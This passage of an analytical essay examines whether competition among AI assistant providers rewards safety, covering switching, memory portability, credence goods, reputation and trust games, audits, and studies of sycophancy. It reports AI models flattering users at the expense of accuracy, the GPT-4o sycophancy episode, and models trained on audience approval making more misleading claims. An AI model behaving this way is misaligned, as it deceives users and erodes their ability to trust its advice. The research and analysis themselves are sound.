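But neither figure measures how many users could leave. Someone with one app may be able to install another, while a person who uses three may depend on one of them for everything important. Multi-homing also lets users leave gradually. Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month, but a subscriber who cuts back in this way still pays OpenAI the full fee.

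Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, but their own respondents were less mobile than that suggests. They asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%:

| Response to a 25% price rise | Share of paying ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

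Even in a survey where most respondents had tried several assistants, only a fifth said they would switch from ChatGPT if its price rose. Some of the others may simply have thought it worth the higher price, and answers about a hypothetical price rise are weak evidence of what people would do.

Many people seem able to switch assistants when they want to. In the survey, 14 of the 45 Claude users had switched from another main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. According to Apptopia, Claude's share of daily users across AI apps rose from 1.4% in January 2026 to 14.9% in September, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8% to 30.7%. People new to AI probably account for some of the change, but Claude could hardly have grown so fast if most users had been firmly locked in.

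### Moving memories between assistants

Anthropic began letting users import memories from other assistants around the start of March 2026. It also opened Claude's memory feature to free users as it tried to keep the new users behind what it called "unprecedented demand", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

Claude's import tool is a prompt, as Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog. Users paste it into their old assistant, which replies with a list of everything it has stored or learned about them. They then paste the list into Claude, which turns it into separate memories. The method needs no cooperation from the old provider, but it depends on the old assistant's list being complete and accurate.

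Some information may also be lost during import. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes imports as experimental and warns that they do not always work. Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may not keep unrelated personal details. Someone who has used ChatGPT for emotional support might find that Claude remembers his job but not a crisis he had last year, which could make its answers less careful as well as less familiar.

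Google announced its own tools on 26 March. Users can transfer memories with a similar prompt. They can also upload a ZIP file of their whole chat history and continue old conversations in Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Android Authority notes that Gemini does not connect directly to the other services, so users still have to move the data themselves. Google's conditions exclude work and school accounts and anyone under 18 (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). An upload can take a day, and if it is interrupted, only some of the chats may transfer.

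Google uses chats imported from other assistants to improve its services, including by training AI models, although users can manage or delete them. A person who leaves another provider because it trains on their conversations could therefore end up giving Google several years of them at once.

No published study seems to measure how much information survives either kind of transfer. In *Sum up what you know about me*, an article for the website TechRadar, Schwartz tried Gemini's memory import and concluded that it fixes AI's "most annoying problem", but that is one reporter's experience. Researchers could easily run a proper test by giving one assistant 100 invented facts about a user, moving them to another, and counting how many the new assistant recalls correctly and how many it uses without prompting.

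Anthropic and Google were trying to catch up with ChatGPT when they released these tools. This fits Farrell and Klemperer's view that large companies often gain from incompatibility, while smaller rivals have more reason to remove obstacles to switching. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic let users download their chats, and Google's instructions rely on those downloads.

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to obtain, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided to a company and to pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically and on the basis of the person's consent or a contract. EU data protection authorities interpret it as covering information that people supply or generate by using a service, but not what the company infers from that information. A user's messages to an assistant should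 therefore qualify, but the profile the assistant has built from them may not, even though the profile may be what the user would miss most after switching.

A user's right to export data does not oblige a rival provider to import it. At launch, Google's import tools were unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where people had some of the strongest legal rights to take their chats elsewhere. The tools have since become available in the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring continuous, real-time portability. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but this requirement applies only to services the European Commission has designated.

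Buttle wants regulators to make personal data easy to move between AI systems. He compares this with the rules that let people keep their phone number when they changed networks, which he says made mobile calls much cheaper. But a phone number works the same way on every network, while the usefulness of a transferred memory depends on how the new assistant interprets it. A common format for memories would help, but it would not transfer users' habits or their attachment to an assistant.

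### How much mobility safety needs

Making it easier to leave frees refusal-averse users as well as discerning ones. In the earlier example, each user was worth 10 to a provider and a safe default cost 1. For each original user, the safe default earns more than the unsafe one by

*k*(10*sd* − 9*t*) − 1,

where *s* and *t* are again the shares of discerning and refusal-averse users, *d* is the chance that a discerning user learns of unsafe behaviour, and *k* is the share of would-be leavers who can move.

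Suppose that 40% of users are discerning, 10% are refusal-averse, and all the discerning users know what they are getting. The expression becomes 3.1*k* − 1, so the provider gains from safety only if *k*, the share of users wanting to leave who are able to switch, exceeds about 32%. If only people who already use a second assistant could switch, Apptopia's figures would put *k* below 20%, and the provider would choose the unsafe default. If *k* were the 82% that Awan and colleagues found among enthusiasts, the provider would choose the safe default.

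The required share depends heavily on how many users dislike refusals:

| Discerning users | Refusal-averse users | Share of would-be leavers who must be able to move |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 32% |
| 40% | 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 30% | No share is enough |

In the last case, easier switching makes the unsafe default more attractive. The unsafe default earns the provider 1 more per original user than the safe default if nobody can switch, and 1.7 more if everyone can. Import tools and portability rules therefore make the safe default more attractive only when 10*sd* is greater than 9*t*, meaning that the number of informed, discerning users must be more than nine-tenths the number of refusal-averse users.

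If refusal-averse users are mostly enthusiasts, more of them may be able to switch. Suppose 80% of refusal-averse users can switch and, as before, 40% of all users are discerning and 10% are refusal-averse. Safety is then profitable only if at least 43% of discerning users can switch. An import tool that only enthusiasts discover could make a safe default less profitable, while one shown on a new user's first screen would be more likely to reach people who have never tried a rival.

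## Safety that users cannot see

Even when switching is easy, users will not leave a provider over unsafe behaviour they never learn about. They could talk to an assistant every day for a year without finding out whether its provider cut short the safety tests.

### What buyers can judge, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they discover through use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter illustrate the difference in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with clothes, which shoppers can examine in a store, and wine, which they have to drink to judge. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Their typical example was repair work. When a car runs again, its owner knows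 the fault is gone but not whether the mechanic had to replace the part.

Sellers seem to exploit this kind of ignorance. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It also cites a US government survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

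An AI assistant has qualities of all three sorts:

| What a user might want to know | When the user can find out |
|---|---|
| Price, published privacy terms, whether parental controls exist | Before signing up |
| How often the assistant refuses ordinary requests, its tone, its obvious mistakes | After some use |
| Whether its advice is slightly biased or flattering | Often never |
| How it treats someone in an acute crisis | Only in a crisis |
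| Whether the company keeps to its privacy terms | Not through use |
| Whether it helps other people commit fraud | Not through use |
| How long the company tested it, and how it controls models in its own offices | Not through use |

The same practice can appear in two rows. Before signing up, a user can read a company's promise that no human will review his conversations, but he cannot check that the company keeps it. People often don't look up even what they could. Most of Zou's respondents, for example, did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

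Refusals are harder to classify because the user sees the refusal but usually can't tell whether an answer would have been dangerous. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it overtreatment when a seller supplies more than the customer needs and undertreatment when he supplies too little. Users complain when a provider refuses too much. When it refuses too little, the people it helped will make few complaints, and the victims may never learn that an assistant was involved.

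In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers of credence goods treat customers honestly if a few conditions hold. One is that either customers can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for doing too little. Users of an assistant cannot verify how its maker tested it. Liability works best when someone can trace the harm to its source, which is difficult if, for example, a fraudster used three different assistants to write his emails.

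### Why use teaches users so little

Suppose that one assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000 and another in one out of 20,000. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous advice that year with the first assistant and a 95% chance with the second. The two would seem equally safe to nearly all users, although the first gives dangerous advice twice as often.

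To be 95% sure that an assistant's failure rate was below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Users of a popular assistant together have that many in a very short time, but they would have to recognise the failures and report them to someone who also knew how many conversations had gone well. The provider can best do this count, but it has less reason than anyone else to publish a bad result.

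Updates make users' past experience less useful. A provider can replace the model behind a product, or change the instructions and filters around it, without renaming the product or telling users. What a user learned about an assistant in March may no longer be true in June. Users who notice that the answers have changed will still find it hard to tell whether the company weakened a safeguard, retrained the model or made it cheaper to run.

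Users are not present when a company trains a model or lets its own staff use it. The agent break-ins of 2026, for example, began in providers' own evaluations. A company could take large risks at this stage and still sell a polite and careful assistant, so users learn almost nothing about those risks by talking to the product.

### How hidden quality can disappear

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of how hidden quality affects a market. In its example, sellers know which used cars are bad but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them. Average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more sellers withdraw.

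The same could happen to assistants. Suppose a careful assistant costs $18 a month to supply and is worth $22 to a user, while a careless one costs $10 and is worth $12. Half the providers are careful, but users can't tell which. A user would pay at most the average value, $17. Careful providers lose money at that price and leave the market. Once users realise that only careless assistants remain, they pay no more than $12, although the careful assistant would have produced a larger gain ($4 a month instead of $2).

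If three-quarters of providers were careful, the average value would be $19.50 and the careful ones could stay in business. But an AI provider, unlike the owner of a used car, chooses the quality of what it sells. Each careful provider could save $8 a month per user by becoming careless without anyone noticing.

Akerlof's result depends on sellers not carrying a reputation from one sale to the next. OpenAI and Google sell to the same people every month under well-known names, so they could lose future sales if they earned a bad reputation.

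### When a reputation is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that buyers freely tell one another everything. A seller that cheats one customer therefore loses all its customers in the next period.

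Even that is not enough if competition has pushed the price down to cost. The company then earns no profit from honest sales, so it loses nothing by giving them up and gains by cheating once. Buyers can rely on its promise only if they pay enough above cost that the present value of the profit it expects from staying honest exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. Spending on a brand can also help, because the company cannot recover that money if customers abandon the brand.

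Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the extra payment has to be. He published a later version as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let *c*(*q*) be the cost of supplying quality *q*, *c*(*q*<sub>0</sub>) the cost of the lowest quality that a seller can get away with openly, and *r* the interest rate per period. If buyers discover the true quality after one period, the price must be

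*p*(*q*) = *c*(*q*) + *r* × [*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*<sub>0</sub>)].

The last term is the interest on what the seller could save by cheating. Suppose an assistant costs $18 a month to supply without a safeguard and $20 with it, and the interest rate is 1% a month. A price of $20.02 is then enough to deter the provider from omitting the safeguard.

But Shapiro also considered qualities that buyers may fail to notice even after purchase, and gave safety features as his example. If buyers have only a chance *h* of observing the true quality in each period, the interest rate in the formula becomes *r*/*h*:

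| Chance per month that buyers observe the true quality | Extra payment needed | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.02 | $20.02 |
| 10% | $0.20 | $20.20 |
| 1% | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| 0.1% | $20.00 | $40.00 |

So reputation can support qualities at very little cost if users can detect them within a year or so, but it becomes far too expensive when users almost never can. In the last row, users would have to pay $22 a month more than for the unsafe assistant to get a safeguard that costs $2.

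A high *r* has the same effect as a low *h*. A company cares less about sales five years from now if it is short of cash, or if its managers believe the next two years will decide which companies survive. Free users make the calculation harder because the provider earns no margin on them. It still has something to lose if it expects to earn from them later through advertising or subscriptions.

Buyers must also know which company to punish. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers cannot identify the company behind a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. Similarly, people who blame "AI" for a scandal at one provider may trust every assistant a little less, and careful companies would then bear part of the loss.

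Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, objects that Klein and Leffler assume companies do not compete for market share. She argues that a company can win customers from its rivals by offering high quality at a lower price, if buyers still believe the promise. This competition may remove some of the price premium that kept companies honest. Other economists have built models in which high quality survives such competition, so theory does not settle whether a price war between assistants would destroy the value of a reputation for safety.

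Reputation also works with a delay. According to Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), sellers who set their quality permanently choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it, because the reward for high quality arrives late. In the model in Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), better companies still end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality inaccurately after use, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. This process can move users away from an assistant that gives bad medical advice, if enough patients notice that they are not getting better, but not from one that pleases its users while harming other people.

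### A game of trusting and checking

In these models of reputation, buyers receive information without having to look for it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that users must spend time or effort to get it. The paper defines trust as checking less often. A user might check by verifying an assistant's answers or by looking up how an auditor rated the assistant.

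Their game pairs a user with a company that makes AI, over *r* rounds (here *r* is a number of rounds, not an interest rate). The company chooses to be safe or unsafe. The user follows one of five strategies:

- use the product in every round and never check;
- never use it;
- check in every round, and stop using the product once it proves unsafe;
- check in every round until the product has been safe several times in a row, then only now and then;
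- check in every round until the product has been unsafe several times in a row, then stay away and look only now and then.

Let *b* be what the company earns from a user who adopts its product, *c* the extra cost of making it safe, and *v* the penalty that an institution such as a regulator imposes for unsafe products. Take *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and ten rounds. The company's average payoff per round is then:

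| User's strategy | Safe company | Unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | *b* − *c* = 3 | *b* − *v* = 3.5 |
| Never use | −*c* = −1 | 0 |
| Any of the three strategies that involve checking | *b* − *c* = 3 | (*b* − *v*)/*r* = 0.35 |

An unsafe company earns more from users who never check. From those who do check, it earns 3.5 in the first round and nothing in the other nine. If *x* is the share of users who never check and the rest all do, safety pays when

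3 > 3.5*x* + 0.35(1 − *x*),

which means when *x* is below about 84%. As few as 16% of users could protect the other 84%, much like the discerning minority that keeps a shared default safe.

However, the calculation assumes that a single check always reveals unsafe behaviour. For credence qualities that is far too generous. Suppose instead that each check has only a certain chance of revealing it, and that users who check go on doing so in every round:

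| Chance that a check reveals unsafe behaviour | Average rounds of use before leaving, out of 10 | Unsafe company's payoff from a user who checks | Share of users who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.35 | 16% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 2.28 | 41% |
| 5% | 8.0 | 2.81 | 72% |
| 3% | 8.8 | 3.06 | No share is enough |

Checks that detect unsafe behaviour half the time are nearly as good as perfect ones, because users can check again in the next round. But if checks detect less than about 3.5% of unsafe behaviour, the company does better by being unsafe, even if every user checks constantly. Trying a few awkward questions on a new assistant may well detect a smaller share than that of rare failures, and certainly detects a smaller share of the company's unsafe conduct during training.

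### Why users stop checking

Checking takes effort and brings no benefit when the product turns out to be safe. Suppose a safe product is worth 4 to a user, an unsafe one does net harm of 0.8, and each check reduces the user's payoff by 0.5. Bashir and colleagues use the first two values in their simulations and vary the third. If all products are safe, a user who never checks gets 4 per round, one who always checks gets 3.5, and one who checks for three rounds and then in a quarter of the remaining ones averages 3.76.

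People in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the habit of checking dies out. Constant checking beats never checking only if more than about 69% of companies are unsafe. For occasional checking, the threshold is 52%. If the effort of checking is set at 0.1, these thresholds fall to 14% and 7% respectively. Still, users will always prefer not to check when the danger is low enough.

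Once more than 84% of users never check whether a product is safe, companies gain by becoming unsafe. If users are then hurt, some will start checking again and companies may improve, until checking seems like a waste of time again. Bashir and colleagues found such cycles in a simulation where a check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5. When it reduced the payoff by 1, users at first trusted companies without checking, the companies took advantage of them, and almost everyone stopped using the product.

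Three outcomes can last in their mathematical analysis of very large populations:

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Companies are unsafe and nobody uses their products | Unsafe products leave users worse off than having none |
| Companies are unsafe and everybody uses their products | Users still gain something from unsafe products, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
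| Companies are safe and everybody uses their products | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

In the last outcome, users no longer check, so a company doesn't expect to lose any of them by cutting corners. It compares the payoff from being safe, *b* − *c*, with the payoff from being unsafe, *b* − *v*, and stays safe if the penalty *v* is larger than the cost *c*. In the example, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 would cut the unsafe company's payoff from 3.5 to 2.5, below the 3 that a safe company earns. This is why Bashir and colleagues conclude that users' vigilance cannot replace penalties.

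A sufficient penalty doesn't guarantee the good outcome, though. If unsafe products are harmful enough, a market that nobody trusts is also stable, whatever the penalty, because a company that becomes safe pays for safety and still has no customers.

The simulations also soften the conclusion about penalties. In several of them the penalty was 0.1 and the cost of safety 0.5, so penalties alone could not have kept companies safe, but companies still became safe when checking cost little. In another set of simulations, software agents learned by trial and error instead of copying one another, and enough of them kept checking to keep companies safe even when checking cost 1. When it cost 2, half the value of the product, safe behaviour disappeared. But when the agents tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of companies remained safe at that cost. A market may therefore benefit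 from a few people who test assistants out of curiosity, even when the benefit to them no longer justifies the cost.

The game has no competing developers, so a user who leaves an unsafe company gets nothing. A real user can switch to a safer rival and lose much less, which makes leaving more attractive and checking more useful. Bashir and colleagues suggest adding competing developers in later work.

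It also assumes that harm falls on the user. Suppose an assistant helps its users as well as any other but will also help criminals. Users gain nothing by discovering this, unless they care about the victims, and they lose a useful product if they act on it. In the game, they are best off never checking, however easy checking is. The market then tends toward everybody using unsafe products, and only a penalty larger than the cost of safety prevents this.

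### Trusting the regulator instead

Users could avoid most of the effort of checking if someone competent did it for them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models this with users, companies and regulators. Regulators can enforce safety rules or save themselves the expense, and they receive funding only when people use AI. Several of the same researchers later worked on *Trust or Check?*.

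If users cannot tell a good regulator from a lazy one, the lazy one does better, because both receive the same funding but only the good one pays for inspections. Harsher punishments for companies don't change this, because nobody bothers to impose them.

Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse to use AI if that reputation is bad. Suppose funding is worth 4 to a regulator, enforcement costs 0.5, all companies are currently safe, and a share *w* of users base their choice on the regulator's reputation. The regulator keeps those users by enforcing the rules and gains 4*w* − 0.5, so it will enforce them if *w* is more than 12.5%. In the published simulations, low enforcement costs led to effective regulation, safe products and trusting users.

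With an enforcement cost of 5, the regulator would lose money even if every user watched its reputation. At that cost, conditional trust could not produce safe development in the simulations, and it sometimes reduced the use of AI that would still have benefited people. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible because regulators must compete with AI companies for computing power and skilled staff to evaluate the most capable models.

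Following one regulator's reputation is easier than judging a dozen assistants. But the quality of an inspection is itself a credence quality, and in the model users are assumed to know it. The inspector may also be a private audit firm that wants to keep its clients. Alalawi and colleagues recommend a register of models so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system. Without one, users could go on trusting an assistant in autumn because of a favourable report on a different version released in spring.

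Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replayed the 2024 game with language models in the roles of user, company and regulator. The models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, were more pessimistic than the theory predicts and often chose not to trust AI. Conditional trust tended to make the companies and regulators behave worse, though the results depended on which model was playing. This is weak evidence about people, because a language model may choose a move based on text about AI regulation in its training data rather than on the game's payoffs.

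### How often users would have to find out

The earlier condition for a safe shared default to pay shows how often discerning users would have to learn of unsafe behaviour:

*s* · *k* · *d* > 0.1 + 0.9 · *t* · *k*.

Suppose that 40% of users are discerning (*s* = 0.4), 10% are refusal-averse (*t* = 0.1), and half of those who want to leave are able to (*k* = 0.5). The condition becomes 0.2*d* > 0.145, so a discerning user must have more than about a 72% chance of learning that the default is unsafe. If everyone who wanted to leave could, the threshold would be 47.5%.

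These figures are hard to reach even for practices that companies describe in public. If discerning users were as well informed about safety as Zou's respondents were about training on conversations, *d* would be about 40%. The provider would then choose the unsafe default unless nearly three-quarters of its users were discerning.

People mostly learn about a company's hidden conduct through the news, so many of them find out at the same time. *d* is therefore the chance that the story comes out, multiplied by the share of discerning users who hear it and connect it with their assistant. If 90% of them would do so, the story has to come out about four times out of five. A provider that shortens its tests probably faces a lower chance of exposure than that, since shorter tests often lead to no visible accident. A 13% chance of discovery each month would just about be enough over a year, whereas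 a 1% monthly chance would add up to only 11%.

### Disclosure, ratings and audits

System cards are reports that providers publish about a model's abilities, its risks and the tests they ran before releasing it. They make some hidden facts public. Few users are likely to read a long technical document before choosing an assistant, so the cards can influence them mainly through journalists and researchers who read the cards.

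The provider also writes the card and can leave out embarrassing tests, so readers have to trust it on the same points they already couldn't check. But a false statement is riskier for the provider than leaving something out, because an employee or a court may expose it later. The cards therefore have some value even when nobody can verify them at the time. They are weaker evidence about a product that has changed since its release, and about models that a company uses only internally.

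Independent indices make providers easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much they disclose. In the terms of the trust game, a grade shortens a check from hours of reading to a few seconds. But graders who rely on published documents can only reward what companies choose to reveal, and a company can score well on disclosure even if the practices it discloses are bad. Providers may improve whatever raises their grades with the least effort. A single grade also lumps together qualities that different users care about, such as privacy and protection against weapons.

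Audits could verify what companies disclose. Lawmakers in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405) have taken up the subject. How such laws affect user choice depends on whether auditors can see more than the public can, whether they publish anything an outsider can understand, and who pays them. If the company chooses its auditor, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one.

An audit law can also work without informing users. If it punishes unsafe conduct, it raises the penalty in the game by Bashir and colleagues. A provider's expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and a provider that skips it has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $500 million to outweigh the saving. Better audits raise the chance of being caught, so a smaller fine is enough.

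A legal minimum standard also reduces the extra payment needed to maintain a reputation, because in Shapiro's formula that payment depends on how far a cheating seller can cut quality. Suppose the law required, and inspectors enforced, half of the $2 safeguard. A provider could then save only $1 by cheating, so every extra payment in the table would fall by half. A minimum standard therefore makes it less tempting to break a promise to exceed it, but it may also leave fewer people checking whether any provider does, just as a price cap in Armstrong's example led buyers to stop comparing offers. As Shapiro notes, a minimum standard also removes products that some buyers would have preferred, and refusal-averse users would be among those who lose out.

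Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and examine its models before and during their use. Anthropic has agreed to accept them. Of all these measures, this one gives outsiders the closest view of conduct that users cannot observe, including training and internal use. Its effect on users depends on what the evaluators may publish. If they can only advise the company in private, they may well make its models safer, but discerning users will know no more than before about which provider to choose. Evaluators who need the company's permission to stay also have a reason to be tactful. If they had a right to publish their findings, and a contract that the company could not end because of what they published, users could infer more from the absence of reported problems.

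The evidence on whether such measures affect which assistant users choose is indirect. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* found that participants bid real money for a label that identified safe AI systems, which suggests that people will use safety information when it is simple, certain and available at the moment of choice. System cards meet none of these conditions. Ratings could be simple, but no grader can guarantee that its ratings are right, and users usually don't see them when they sign up. Claude's small share among Zou's respondents showed that a good reputation isn't enough by itself either.

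A provider's growth after a good safety rating would be weak evidence that the rating attracted users, because a new model or a price cut in the same month could also explain it. An app store or price-comparison site could test this better by showing an independent safety grade beside each assistant to a random half of its visitors and no grade to the rest. If the two groups later chose different assistants, and the difference lasted beyond the first month, the grade would have influenced users' choices. Varying the price as well would show how much more users would pay for a safer provider.

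## When users reward less safe behaviour

Ratings and audits can help users find the safer assistant, but they do little good if users prefer a less safe one. Many people like an assistant that agrees with them too readily. Safeguards hinder honest work as well as crime, and some of the worst harm falls on people who never chose the assistant. In each case, a provider may win users by being less safe.

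### What users think of flattery

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions. People who answered general requests for advice endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. The models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

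They then ran two experiments to see how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The table compares participants' ratings after a sycophantic response with those after a critical one.

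| Rating | Imagined dispute | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A later version of the study appeared in *Science* with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all. According to The Decoder, 75% of participants who had read a critical response apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

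These results probably exaggerate how much a provider gains from flattery. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. No company would sell such a product, and participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the praise. Participants also only said how likely they were to return.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.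 Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice.

In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the assistant as to close friends and family.

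Users do not seem to want ever more flattery, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a series of economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the participant was inclined to do. With a more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

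Conlon and Schwardmann also found that, on average, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, probably because its answers still contained facts and arguments those people had missed. Advice from a mildly sycophantic assistant can therefore be better than no advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. In its user study, people were less satisfied with an assistant designed to be objective than with the ordinary version (3.76 compared with 4.41), and they trusted it less. But making the assistant more sycophantic than the ordinary version did not significantly increase satisfaction, trust or respect.

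Together, the experiments suggest that users want roughly the amount of flattery they already get. A provider that removed flattery while its competitors kept it would probably lose some users, and one that added more would gain few. These incentives would keep sycophancy near its present level, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no steady rise over time when they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. But their participants were making economic decisions, and people talking about a quarrel with a sister may want more reassurance.

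Sycophantic assistants may appeal to users partly because users don't notice the flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. A user who asks for a second opinion and hears only his own repeated doesn't get what he asked for. If users could see a sycophancy score when choosing an assistant, some might choose differently, although others would still choose the one that made them feel better.

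### The case of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sam Altman called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the company admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. Before the release, it had also let a small share of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. The company had relied on which product users preferred, as a market does, and they had preferred the worse one. OpenAI reversed its decision only after open complaints.

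*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users valued the validation and used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist. Others said that its praise had become meaningless, and about 1.29% of the discussions described a loss of trust.

Users pushed in the other direction in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as it launched GPT-5. Many people protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's writing and others because they felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

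These users wanted a model that many of them found warmer than its successor. They were not asking for the April update, which had been gone for months. Warmth is valuable to someone who is lonely or writing fiction, but OpenAI could not restore that model's warmth without its tendency to agree too easily.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users could no longer choose it by then, so its share among users who could must have been higher. Falling use may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI was facing a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

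Complaints had thus made ChatGPT less sycophantic in April and more sycophantic in August. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers had earlier deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest descriptions of their personalities.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou, tests what happens when developers train models on an audience's approval. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about the news.

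During training, a model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model but with different life stories, commented on the versions and picked one. The model then learned to write more like the version that most of them preferred. In one of the two training methods, it also learned to predict their comments. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the texts for false or misleading claims before and after training. These are the results for the method that used the comments:

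| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

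A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50% of its contests. In a typical case, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description had not mentioned silicone. But deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

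The paper's summary, cited earlier, pairs some results that were not obtained together. The 6.3% rise in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points increased misleading pitches by only 5.7%. The election figures combine results from different models. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media and the 7.5-point gain in engagement were obtained together, with disinformation rising from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

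The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with simple profiles of age, income and education, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements still became more common. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

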